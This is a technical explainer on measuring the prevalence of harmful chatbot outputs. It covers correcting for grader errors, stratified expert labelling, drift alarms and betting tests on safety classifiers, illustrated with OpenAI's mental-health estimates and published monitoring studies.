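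*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method carefully to a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, the researchers randomly redrew both the papers and these accuracy counts 10,000 times and repeated the correction each time. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the grader's accuracy as well as sampling error.

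This is much better than reporting the raw share, but 94 dissimilar pairs are too few to estimate specificity precisely. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-flag rate from about 0.7% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 5%. The researchers also had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

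### Labelling where the cases are

Experts can learn much more from reading the same number of conversations if the developer doesn't choose them purely at random. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples each at a different rate, and weights each group's results by its size.

Flagged conversations are the obvious stratum to sample heavily, because 44% of them are true cases. The hard part is the 2,000 cases that the grader missed, which lie scattered among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 5,000. A grader that returns scores can help here, since many missed cases will have scores just below the cut-off. Suppose the 200,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 1,600 of the missed cases. The developer might then divide 10,000 expert labels like this:

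| Stratum | Conversations | True cases | Expert labels | Cases found, on average | Conversations each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17,990 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 445 | 18 |
| Unflagged, higher score | 200,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 16 | 100 |
| Unflagged, low score | 9,782,010 | 400 | 7,000 | 0.3 | 1,397 |

The experts find about 461 cases instead of 10. Dividing 461 by 10,000 would give a prevalence of 4.6%, which is far too high, so the cases have to be weighted. Each case found among the flagged conversations stands for 18 cases, and each one found among the higher-scoring unflagged conversations stands for 100. In most weeks the experts will find no cases in the low-scoring stratum, and the estimate will be about 9,600 cases, or 0.096%. If they find one there, the estimate rises to about 11,000, or 0.11%.

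On average, this design is as precise as reading 125,000 conversations chosen at random. The developer should still be careful in weeks when the sample from the low-scoring stratum contains no cases. Even with none found in 7,000 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 7,000, which would mean about 4,200 missed cases across the stratum. The upper limit for such a week should therefore be about 0.14%, however precise the estimates from the other two strata are.

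Experts will usually find nothing in the stratum that gets 7,000 labels, but if nobody reads any of those conversations, no weighting can recover the cases in them. Cases from user complaints or press reports are no substitute, because they may be easier to recognise than unreported ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's answers. They wanted to know how likely a model is to answer a given prompt harmfully, when it might do so only once in 10,000 tries. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered version, and multiplied each result by a weight:

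$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the original model}}{\text{probability of the answer under the altered model}}$$

An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original gets a hundredth of the weight. With this method, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had repeatedly asked the original model. They could calculate the weights exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every answer. Nobody knows the probability that a user will start a particular conversation, so this method can't replace stratified sampling of traffic. It can show how risky a model's answers to a known prompt are, but not how often people send that prompt.

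Stratified labels also provide the grader's sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the experts find that 55.5% of the flagged conversations they read are false flags, which implies about 9,990 false flags in total. This measures specificity far better than a random sample does. Putting these error rates into the Rogan–Gladen correction for the same week returns exactly the prevalence that the weighted count already gave. The correction saves work only when the developer reuses the error rates in a week when experts label nothing, and its accuracy then depends on whether those rates still hold.

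### Combining a few labels with many flags

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the experts' estimate and uses the grader to adjust it. In its general form, known as PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{traffic}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the share of expert-labelled conversations that are cases, the two *q*'s are the flagged shares in all traffic and in the labelled sample, and λ sets how much the difference between them changes the estimate. Suppose experts find 12 cases in a random sample of 10,000, or 0.12%. The grader flagged 0.21% of that sample but only 0.18% of all traffic, so the sample probably also contained a higher share of true cases than all traffic does. With λ at 1, as in the original method, the estimate drops to 0.09%.

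PPI++ sets λ to the value that minimizes the random error. For the imaginary grader that value is about 0.44, the same as the grader's positive predictive value, because each extra flag represents about 0.44 of a case. The estimate is then 0.107%. Compared with a simple count of the experts' cases, this λ makes the interval about 20% narrower, whereas λ = 1 would make it about 10% wider. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that PPI++ uses the labels more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction when verdicts are yes or no.

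PPI++ also requires no assumption about the grader's quality. If the grader is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is close to the one from the experts' labels alone. It does need a labelled sample drawn from the same traffic that the developer wants to describe. For an estimate of this week's traffic, a random sample of this week's conversations meets that condition, but last month's labels may not.

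The Rogan–Gladen correction instead assumes label shift, meaning that sensitivity and specificity stay the same while prevalence can change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that the correction can be written in the same form as PPI++, with λ equal to 1/*J*, or 1.25 for the imaginary grader. The methods therefore differ only in how far they move the estimate when the flagged share changes. The table gives the results when a developer labelled conversations in a week with a true rate of 0.10% and applied the labels to a later week.

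| Method | λ | True rate doubles to 0.20% | Specificity falls to 99.8%, true rate still 0.10% | Sensitivity falls to 70%, true rate still 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old expert count, ignoring new flags | 0 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| PPI++ | 0.44 | 0.136% | 0.144% | 0.096% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.180% | 0.200% | 0.090% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 0.200% | 0.225% | 0.087% |

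Only the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the full increase when harm really doubles, but a change in the grader also distorts its estimate the most. PPI++ misses almost two thirds of the real rise because it sets λ to reduce noise within a single population. No value of λ is right in every column, and the developer can't tell from the flags alone which column applies, because doubling the harm raises the flagged share to 0.26% and the fall in specificity raises it to 0.28%.

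Other estimators for label shift work with more than two categories or with scores. For example, if a grader sorts conversations into four levels of severity, the developer can use labelled data to tabulate how often the grader assigns each level to conversations of each true level. The developer can then treat the table as a matrix and apply its inverse to the reported shares to estimate the true shares. With two categories, this method is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

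If the grader gives scores, the developer can correct the estimate by repeating a simple adjustment. The imaginary grader's scores of 0.44 and 0.0002 were right when prevalence was 0.10%, but after prevalence doubles to 0.20%, they average 0.14%. The developer uses Bayes' rule to recalculate each score for a prevalence of 0.14%, which raises the average to 0.16%. Repeating the step gives 0.18%, then 0.19%, and the average settles at 0.20%. This depends on the same assumption as Rogan–Gladen, that cases and non-cases each look the same as they did before.

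### Do a grader's error rates carry over?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues for the Rogan–Gladen correction because a grader's error rates are more stable than the prevalence of the problem. Developers collect expert labels in advance, often from a set built to study the grader's mistakes, so prevalence in that set will differ from prevalence in later traffic. In a simulation, the researchers kept the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but the Rogan–Gladen correction did not.

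But the simulation used the same grader error rates everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the biology answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge used the same instructions for both models, yet both judged Qwen's answers far better than Gemma 3's. For Gemma 4 31B, *J* was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

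Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts showed it 12 to 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, increased that false gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 or 15 points.

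This is a harsh test, because no developer should rely on a grader that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics questions the judges did much better, and their error rates didn't differ clearly between the two models. But the corrected comparison was still wrong. It showed, with high confidence, a deficit of 6 or 9 points when the true difference was close to zero.

A developer makes the same kind of comparison whenever it replaces a chatbot's model and keeps using the old error rates. If the new model adds more caveats to its bad advice, the grader may miss more of it, and the corrected estimate will then show an improvement that didn't happen. Labelling a fresh sample from each model avoids this problem.

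The same paper recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals, alongside any corrected rate, and stating whether the same set of labels was used for several models. It treats a low *J*, or a large difference in *J* between models, as a warning. For rare harms, developers also have to watch specificity itself, because a small drop in it can greatly change the corrected estimate while barely changing *J*. When the imaginary grader's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, *J* falls only from 0.799 to 0.798, but the corrected estimate more than doubles.

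Error rates can also differ between groups of users or subjects, so a change in who uses a service can alter the overall figure. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's new image classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

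The remedy is to correct the estimate for each group separately, such as each language on a chatbot, and then add up the results. This works if error rates are stable within each group. It also requires much more labelling, because experts must find enough true cases in every group, including the small ones.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI published the best-known prevalence estimates for a chatbot in October 2025, as percentages. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people.

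| Possible sign | Users active in a week | People | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

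The announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity, confidence interval or sample size for these prevalence estimates. OpenAI did explain that finding a useful share of the true cases means tolerating some false positives, but not whether it had removed those false positives from the published rates. For events this rare, that matters a great deal. Suppose 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged for psychosis or mania, and the grader's sensitivity is 80%. The true number then depends almost entirely on specificity:

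| Specificity | Corrected share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 99.97% | 0.050% | 400,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 |

The true number can't plausibly be zero, because psychosis and mania exist in any large population. But the announcement doesn't give enough information to choose between 200,000 people and 600,000. The true number could also be higher than 600,000 if OpenAI had already removed false positives but underestimated how many cases its system missed.

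Counting users instead of messages can raise the rate of false flags. If a grader wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user, then someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly counted that week, assuming the errors are independent. The errors probably cluster in the conversations of particular people, such as novelists writing about madness, which would lower the share of users affected. OpenAI didn't publish how it turned flagged messages into an estimate of users.

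The announcement does include one measure of expert reliability. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental-health situations, and pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. However, they were judging whether ChatGPT's response was desirable, not whether the user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so the figure isn't direct evidence of how accurate the prevalence estimates are. It does suggest that expert labels in this field are a rough standard, and that a grader could often disagree with one clinician without being worse than another clinician.

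Raw agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. Two clinicians who each approved a random 80% of responses would agree 68% of the time. McBain and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but their score after correcting for chance agreement was only 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in live traffic by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. Because these estimates compare models, they would need error rates measured separately on each model's responses. The clinicians' ratings also showed a reduction, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. But the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations, so their ratings don't confirm the size of the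 reductions in live traffic.

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, which would show whether the changes had made these problems less common. OpenAI's later posts on the subject don't include that data. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but neither repeats nor revises the prevalence figures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports better results on difficult test conversations and describes the dangerous cases only as "much rarer" than the safe ones.

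A new percentage alone wouldn't show whether the problem had become more or less common, because OpenAI has warned that its tools will change and that later measurements may not be directly comparable. OpenAI would also have to grade old conversations with the new tools, for example by keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of expert-labelled items that it re-grades regularly.

OpenAI has since published this kind of information for another classifier. The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) has sections on the classifier's accuracy for different demographic groups and on its precision in live use. Similar figures for the mental-health grader, along with the number of expert labels behind them, would let outsiders estimate how many of the 560,000 people were flagged wrongly.

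## Can a change be detected before anyone has labelled new data?

Experts may need days or weeks to label a sample, but a grader can score each conversation as soon as it ends. A *drift alarm* is a program that compares recent scores with older ones and alerts the developer when they differ by more than chance would explain. It can catch a large change within a few dozen conversations. But it can't show whether the grader has become less accurate, because that requires knowing which scores are correct.

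### How a drift alarm works

The developer first saves a set of scores from a period when the grader was known to work well. This set, the *frozen reference*, doesn't change while the alarm runs. The alarm also keeps a *sliding window* of, say, the latest 100 scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

After each new score, the alarm calculates the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* between the window and the reference. For every possible cut-off *x*, it finds the share *F(x)* of scores at or below *x* in each set, and then takes the largest gap:

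$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 65% of the scores in the window are, *D* is at least 0.25.

Two samples of ordinary traffic also differ a little, so the alarm needs a threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran the alarm on 50 simulated streams with no shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for the overlap between successive windows, which share 99 of their 100 scores. However, the threshold depends largely on two or three unusual streams, and it limits false alarms only over periods about as long as the simulated streams.

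The reference is frozen because, if new scores kept entering it, scores from after a shift would gradually come to look normal and the change would become harder to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses this problem as "test-time contamination". But ordinary traffic also changes over the months, so an old reference eventually sets off alarms over harmless changes. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, which would reduce these alarms but could also absorb a harmful change that happens slowly. A safer compromise is to replace the reference only after experts have checked a fresh sample.

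Scores can also stay the same while conversations change. If users switch from asking about medicines to asking about investments, the grader might still give 90% of conversations a low score. *Kernel tests* look for such changes in *embeddings*, the long lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. A kernel is a formula that gives two embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. The usual test statistic, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares average similarities:

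$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} + \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{new, old}}$$

If conversations have an average similarity of 0.6 within each group and 0.5 across groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The result is close to zero when both groups come from the same population.

### Why frequent checks need a different test

Suppose a developer runs a test every day, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. A stricter threshold keeps this chance low only for a period chosen in advance.

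A *betting test* has no such time limit. Suppose a grader normally flags 10% of conversations on some sensitive topic. An imaginary player starts with one unit of money and bets that flags have become more common. Each flag multiplies the player's wealth by 2.8, and each unflagged conversation multiplies it by 0.8. In general,

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(x_t - \mu)\bigr)$$

where *x* is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, μ is the normal flagged share (here 0.1) and λ is the size of the bet (here 2). While the share stays at 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the share rises to 30%, the player's wealth typically passes 20 units after about 20 conversations.

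*Ville's inequality* implies that a player who starts a fair game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. A developer who raises an alarm when this wealth reaches 20 units can therefore check after every conversation, with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

The same idea gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals for a rate that are all correct at once with, say, 95% probability. At each step, the interval contains every value of μ that a player hasn't yet become rich by betting against. A series of ordinary 95% intervals is less likely to be all correct, because each new interval is another chance to be wrong.

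A single player is slow to detect a late change. After 100 conversations at the normal rate, the player above typically has less than a thousandth of a unit left. If the rate then changes, the player needs more than 80 conversations to reach 20 units, instead of about 20 conversations. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that starts a new player with one unit at every step and adds up all the players' wealth. Without a change, each player has one unit on average, so the total after 1,000 steps averages 1,000 units. An alarm set at 1,000 units will therefore run for at least 1,000 steps, on average, before a false alarm. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, since false alarms will eventually happen, but the method stays sensitive to late changes.

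The player can also change the bet as evidence comes in, provided each bet is fixed before the next item arrives. Zhou and colleagues had a language model suggest yes-or-no questions that might separate new items from old ones. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model soon settled on questions about ambiance. This monitor detected the change sooner than every fixed monitor except an ideal one that had been given the exact difference between the old and new data. It was also faster than a fixed monitor designed to detect ambiance from the start, because the text chosen to represent ambiance matched the real change poorly.

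All these guarantees assume a fair game, which requires knowing the normal average exactly. Leong simulated a betting test on streams of 500 scores and found false-alarm rates of 0.0% to 0.8% with the true average, but 1.0% to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. Estimating the average from 2,000 scores lowered the rates to 0.2% to 2.2%. Zhou and colleagues prove that their false-alarm guarantee holds as the reference set grows, and 30 items were enough in their experiments.

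Betting tests can be slower than Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms. When Leong gave both methods the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm detected an abrupt shift after an average of 27.5 items, and the betting test after 35.7.

### How well do alarms work on safety classifiers?

Leong's main experiment used four safety classifiers, models that score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, mostly harmful. The five kinds included paraphrased requests, requests in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) and *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Combining the classifiers and kinds of prompt with 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores) gave 800 test cells.

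Leong counted a success only if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. The alarm succeeded in 694 of 800 cells, or 86.8%. The other 106 were all false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream, and no shift went undetected. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Delays varied widely with the combination of classifier and shift, from about 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish.

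The shifts were constructed, and the experiment didn't measure loss of accuracy. A classifier that correctly gave every new prompt a high score would have set off the alarm just as a failing one might. The shifts were much more sudden than most real ones, since all the traffic changed at once. In a smaller test with one classifier, Leong gradually mixed in paraphrased harmful prompts. When these prompts made up 15% of traffic, the alarm caught between 33% and 57% of the shifts, depending on its threshold. It caught every shift only when the prompts made up 25% or 30% of traffic, again depending on the threshold.

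A rare harm is far harder to detect this way. When harmful advice on the imaginary service doubles, the flagged share rises only from 0.18% to 0.26%, a gap of 0.08 percentage points. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need a window of about three million conversations to detect this gap. Comparing the flagged share with its old value would usually reveal the rise within about 25,000 conversations, because random variation in such a small share is also small. The developer should therefore monitor the flagged share directly when the harm is rare.

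Varied traffic caused more false alarms. Leong tested one classifier on a harmless mixture of safety-test prompts, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and longer exchanges, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. A developer should therefore calibrate an alarm on its own production traffic, and probably recalibrate it when a new product attracts a different kind of use.

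### Can reweighting repair the classifier?

After an alarm, the developer wants to adjust for the change without waiting for labels. One method builds on *conformal prediction*, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The developer takes examples with known labels, measures how poorly the classifier's score fits the correct label for each, and finds the level of misfit that 90% of the examples don't exceed. For a new item, the set contains every label whose misfit doesn't exceed that level. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system can pass the item to a person.

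The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, on average, if new items come from the same population as the old examples. Under covariate shift, the developer can restore this guarantee by weighting the old examples:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{how common such items are now}}{\text{how common they were in the old examples}}$$

If non-English conversations grow from 20% to 40% of traffic, each old non-English conversation gets a weight of 2 and each old English one gets a weight of 0.75.

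With whole conversations instead of two language groups, the developer has to estimate these weights. Leong trained a simple model to tell new items from old ones by their embeddings, and calculated the weights from its output. But each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred examples, so for three of the four classifiers the model could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every old example as completely unlike the new traffic, which gave them all the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the adjustment had almost no effect, and no error message appeared.

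On paraphrased requests, Llama Guard 3's sets contained the correct label 89% of the time before the shift and 17.5% afterwards. Reweighting raised that only to 19%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers worked much better on jailbreaks, raising the same classifier's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%, but Leong didn't measure the benefit on the other shifts. The test also violated the method's central assumption, because the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful. A developer who uses reweighting should at least check whether the weights differ from one another.

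### What unlabelled data can't show

Suppose the imaginary service's chatbot tells users in 5,000 conversations a week that two medicines are safe to take together, as in the earlier example, and the grader flags none of those conversations. In world A the advice is sound. In world B a new trial has just found a dangerous interaction, but users haven't heard of it and ask the same questions as before.

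| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | The same 10 million |
| Grader's scores and embeddings | As last week | As last week |
| Flagged share | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Conversations with harmful advice | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| True rate | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 53% |

When conversations stay the same, a method that uses only unlabelled data must give the same answer whether or not the correct labels have changed, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. This is why, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out, detectors that look only at inputs can't find concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

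*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Without restrictions on the classifier, a developer can determine its accuracy from unlabelled data only if other assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct labels. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the developer has to know which one applies, because the same flags can fit both. If the flagged share on the imaginary service rises to 0.26%, label shift implies that harmful advice has doubled to 0.20% of conversations. Under covariate shift, 44% of flagged conversations would still be harmful, and the true rate would be only about 0.14%.

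More unlabelled data doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for conformal sets that must be reliable for each label separately, so that good results on harmless items can't hide failures on harmful ones. Without new labels or an assumption about the shift, a method can be reliable in two situations that produce the same unlabelled data only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them. A small labelled sample removes the problem. By the paper's formula, a classifier with two labels needs at least 42 new examples of each to set useful limits with 90% coverage and 95% confidence. On the imaginary service, finding 42 harmful cases by random sampling would mean reading about 42,000 conversations.

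### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

An alarm can also go off because something has improved. Zhou and colleagues tested their monitors on notes that an AI system drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, using data from 60 days before and after a known model update. Their adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than fixed ones. The questions suggested by the language model showed that doctors less often restructured the drafts or cut unnecessary text after the update, and many rheumatologists reported that the notes had become better organised.

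Some methods try to predict from unlabelled data whether a change has harmed a classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues use the classifier's confidence. If it was right on 90% of old labelled examples, they find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceeded. They then predict that accuracy on new data will equal the share of new items above that level. Across many image and text datasets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But confidence can't reveal the change in world B, because the classifier is as confident there as before.

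Other methods measure how easily a model can be made to disagree with itself. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) takes this approach because earlier monitors gave no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed a version called CALD for models that classify rows of tabular data. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still getting a set of old labelled examples right. These two goals conflict when the new batch resembles the old data, so if the model can easily do both, the old examples are probably a poor guide to the new batch, and CALD raises an alarm.

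The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives some results for a kernel test and for CALD with one of the two models they used.

| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Kernel test raised an alarm | CALD raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
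| Celebrity faces | −4.5 | 46% | 3% |
| Tumour images | −8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Small photographs | −12.4 | 68% | 99% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% |

The kernel test scores well on harmful shifts largely because it raises an alarm for almost any shift, even one that made the model more accurate. CALD is more selective, but it raised an alarm every time on the bank data and missed 29% of the harmful batches of heart data. The researchers also chose one of its settings using known shifted data, which a developer wouldn't have in advance, although a fixed setting performed about as well on average.

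Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only when inputs the model gets wrong become more or less common, but the monitor also responds to changes among inputs the model gets right. They exclude concept drift from their claims.

### Two questions, two tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing changes in data and losses of performance separately. They write about models that predict medical outcomes, not chatbots, but the distinction carries over. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the developer rejects only on strong evidence:

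$$\text{data: } P_{\text{old}} = P_{\text{new}} \qquad\qquad \text{performance: } M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}} \le \tau$$

Here *P* is the distribution of the data, *M* is a performance measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest drop the developer will tolerate. The update to the doctors' notes would fail the first test and pass the second. World B would pass the first test on unlabelled data but could fail the second.

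In their plan, a significant change in the data triggers a performance test, and a drop in performance triggers a search for the affected patient groups. Their first stage includes a test for concept drift, but that test needs labels. A developer who labelled new conversations only after an unlabelled alarm would never discover world B. The developer therefore needs to label a few conversations continuously and can use alarms to decide when to label more. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative items or using cheaper substitutes for expert labels, though they warn that substitutes can also become less reliable over time.

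*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly a small stream of labels can reveal a drop in performance. At each step, the monitor received one item with a correct label and 15 with labels guessed by another model. It used prediction-powered inference to combine them into a confidence sequence for the average error rate since monitoring began. It raised an alarm when the lower end of the interval exceeded the normal error rate by more than a set tolerance.

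In a test with a question-answering model, harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the correct labels. In a test with images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the two alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. A monitor that used no correct labels never raised an alarm in the image test.

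The guessed labels therefore saved some time, but the alarm still needed hundreds of correct labels. For a rare harm, the developer would also need stratified sampling, because a few hundred random conversations would probably include no cases.

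## How can a change in the model be told apart from a change in users, product or grader?

Expert labels can confirm that harmful advice has become more common without showing why. The model may have got worse, or the rise may come from new users, a change elsewhere in the product, or a grader that now applies a different standard. To separate these explanations, a developer has to find comparisons in which only one of these factors can vary.

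### Changes in who uses the system

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations come from ordinary users, who get harmful advice 0.05% of the time. The other 10% come through a companion app, in which the chatbot plays a friend or partner, and the rate there is 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.095%. If the companion app grows to 20% of conversations, the overall rate rises by 47% to 0.14%, although neither group gets worse advice than before.

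The developer can split any change in an overall rate into a part that comes from the mix of groups and a part that comes from changes within them. If *w* is a group's share of conversations, *r* is its rate, and a prime marks the later period, then

$$R' - R = \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{r_g + r'_g}{2}}_{\text{mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}\,(r'_g - r_g)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

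The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa described this split in 1955. Suppose that while the companion app grows, the developer also releases a better model that cuts the rate by a fifth in both groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 90% of conversations, rate 0.05% | 80% of conversations, rate 0.04% |
| Companion app | 10% of conversations, rate 0.5% | 20% of conversations, rate 0.4% |
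| Overall rate | 0.095% | 0.112% |

The overall rate rises by 0.017 percentage points because the change in mix adds 0.0405 points and the better model removes only 0.0235. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and a developer who looked only at the total would blame the model even though it had improved for everyone.

Death rates pose the same problem. In an ageing country, the death rate can rise while people of every age become less likely to die. Statisticians therefore publish an *age-standardised* rate, which they calculate by applying each year's death rates by age to a population with a fixed age structure. If the chatbot's developer keeps the 90/10 mix as its fixed weights, the standardised rate falls from 0.095% to 0.076%, the same 20% improvement that users in each group experienced.

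A standardised rate does not show how much harm there is. In this example, with 10 million conversations a week, cases rise from 9,500 to 11,200, and a developer needs to know about that increase to plan support for the people affected.

The choice of weights can determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. If the rate halves to 0.025% among ordinary users but rises to 0.65% in the companion app, the standardised rate falls by 8% with 90/10 weights and rises by 7% with 80/20 weights. When groups move in opposite directions, the developer should publish the rate for each group.

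Standardisation also depends on how well the groups capture the differences between users. If teenagers replace adults on the companion app, the mix of companion and other users stays the same, and any effect appears as a change within the companion group. A group that didn't exist in the base period has no weight. The split also doesn't identify what caused the change in mix. If companion users came because the new model is warmer, the change in mix is itself an effect of the model.

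### Changes to the product

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without training anything, for example by switching the default model, rewriting the system prompt, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations or giving it a tool such as web search. If the rate jumps the day after such a change, the change is an obvious possible cause, but a school holiday or a news story may also have brought in different conversations that week.

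In an *A/B comparison*, the developer randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one. Both groups have the same mix of people on average and experience the same events. The grader may still make different mistakes on the two versions' answers, as the judges of Gemma's and Qwen's answers did, so experts should label a sample of answers from each group.

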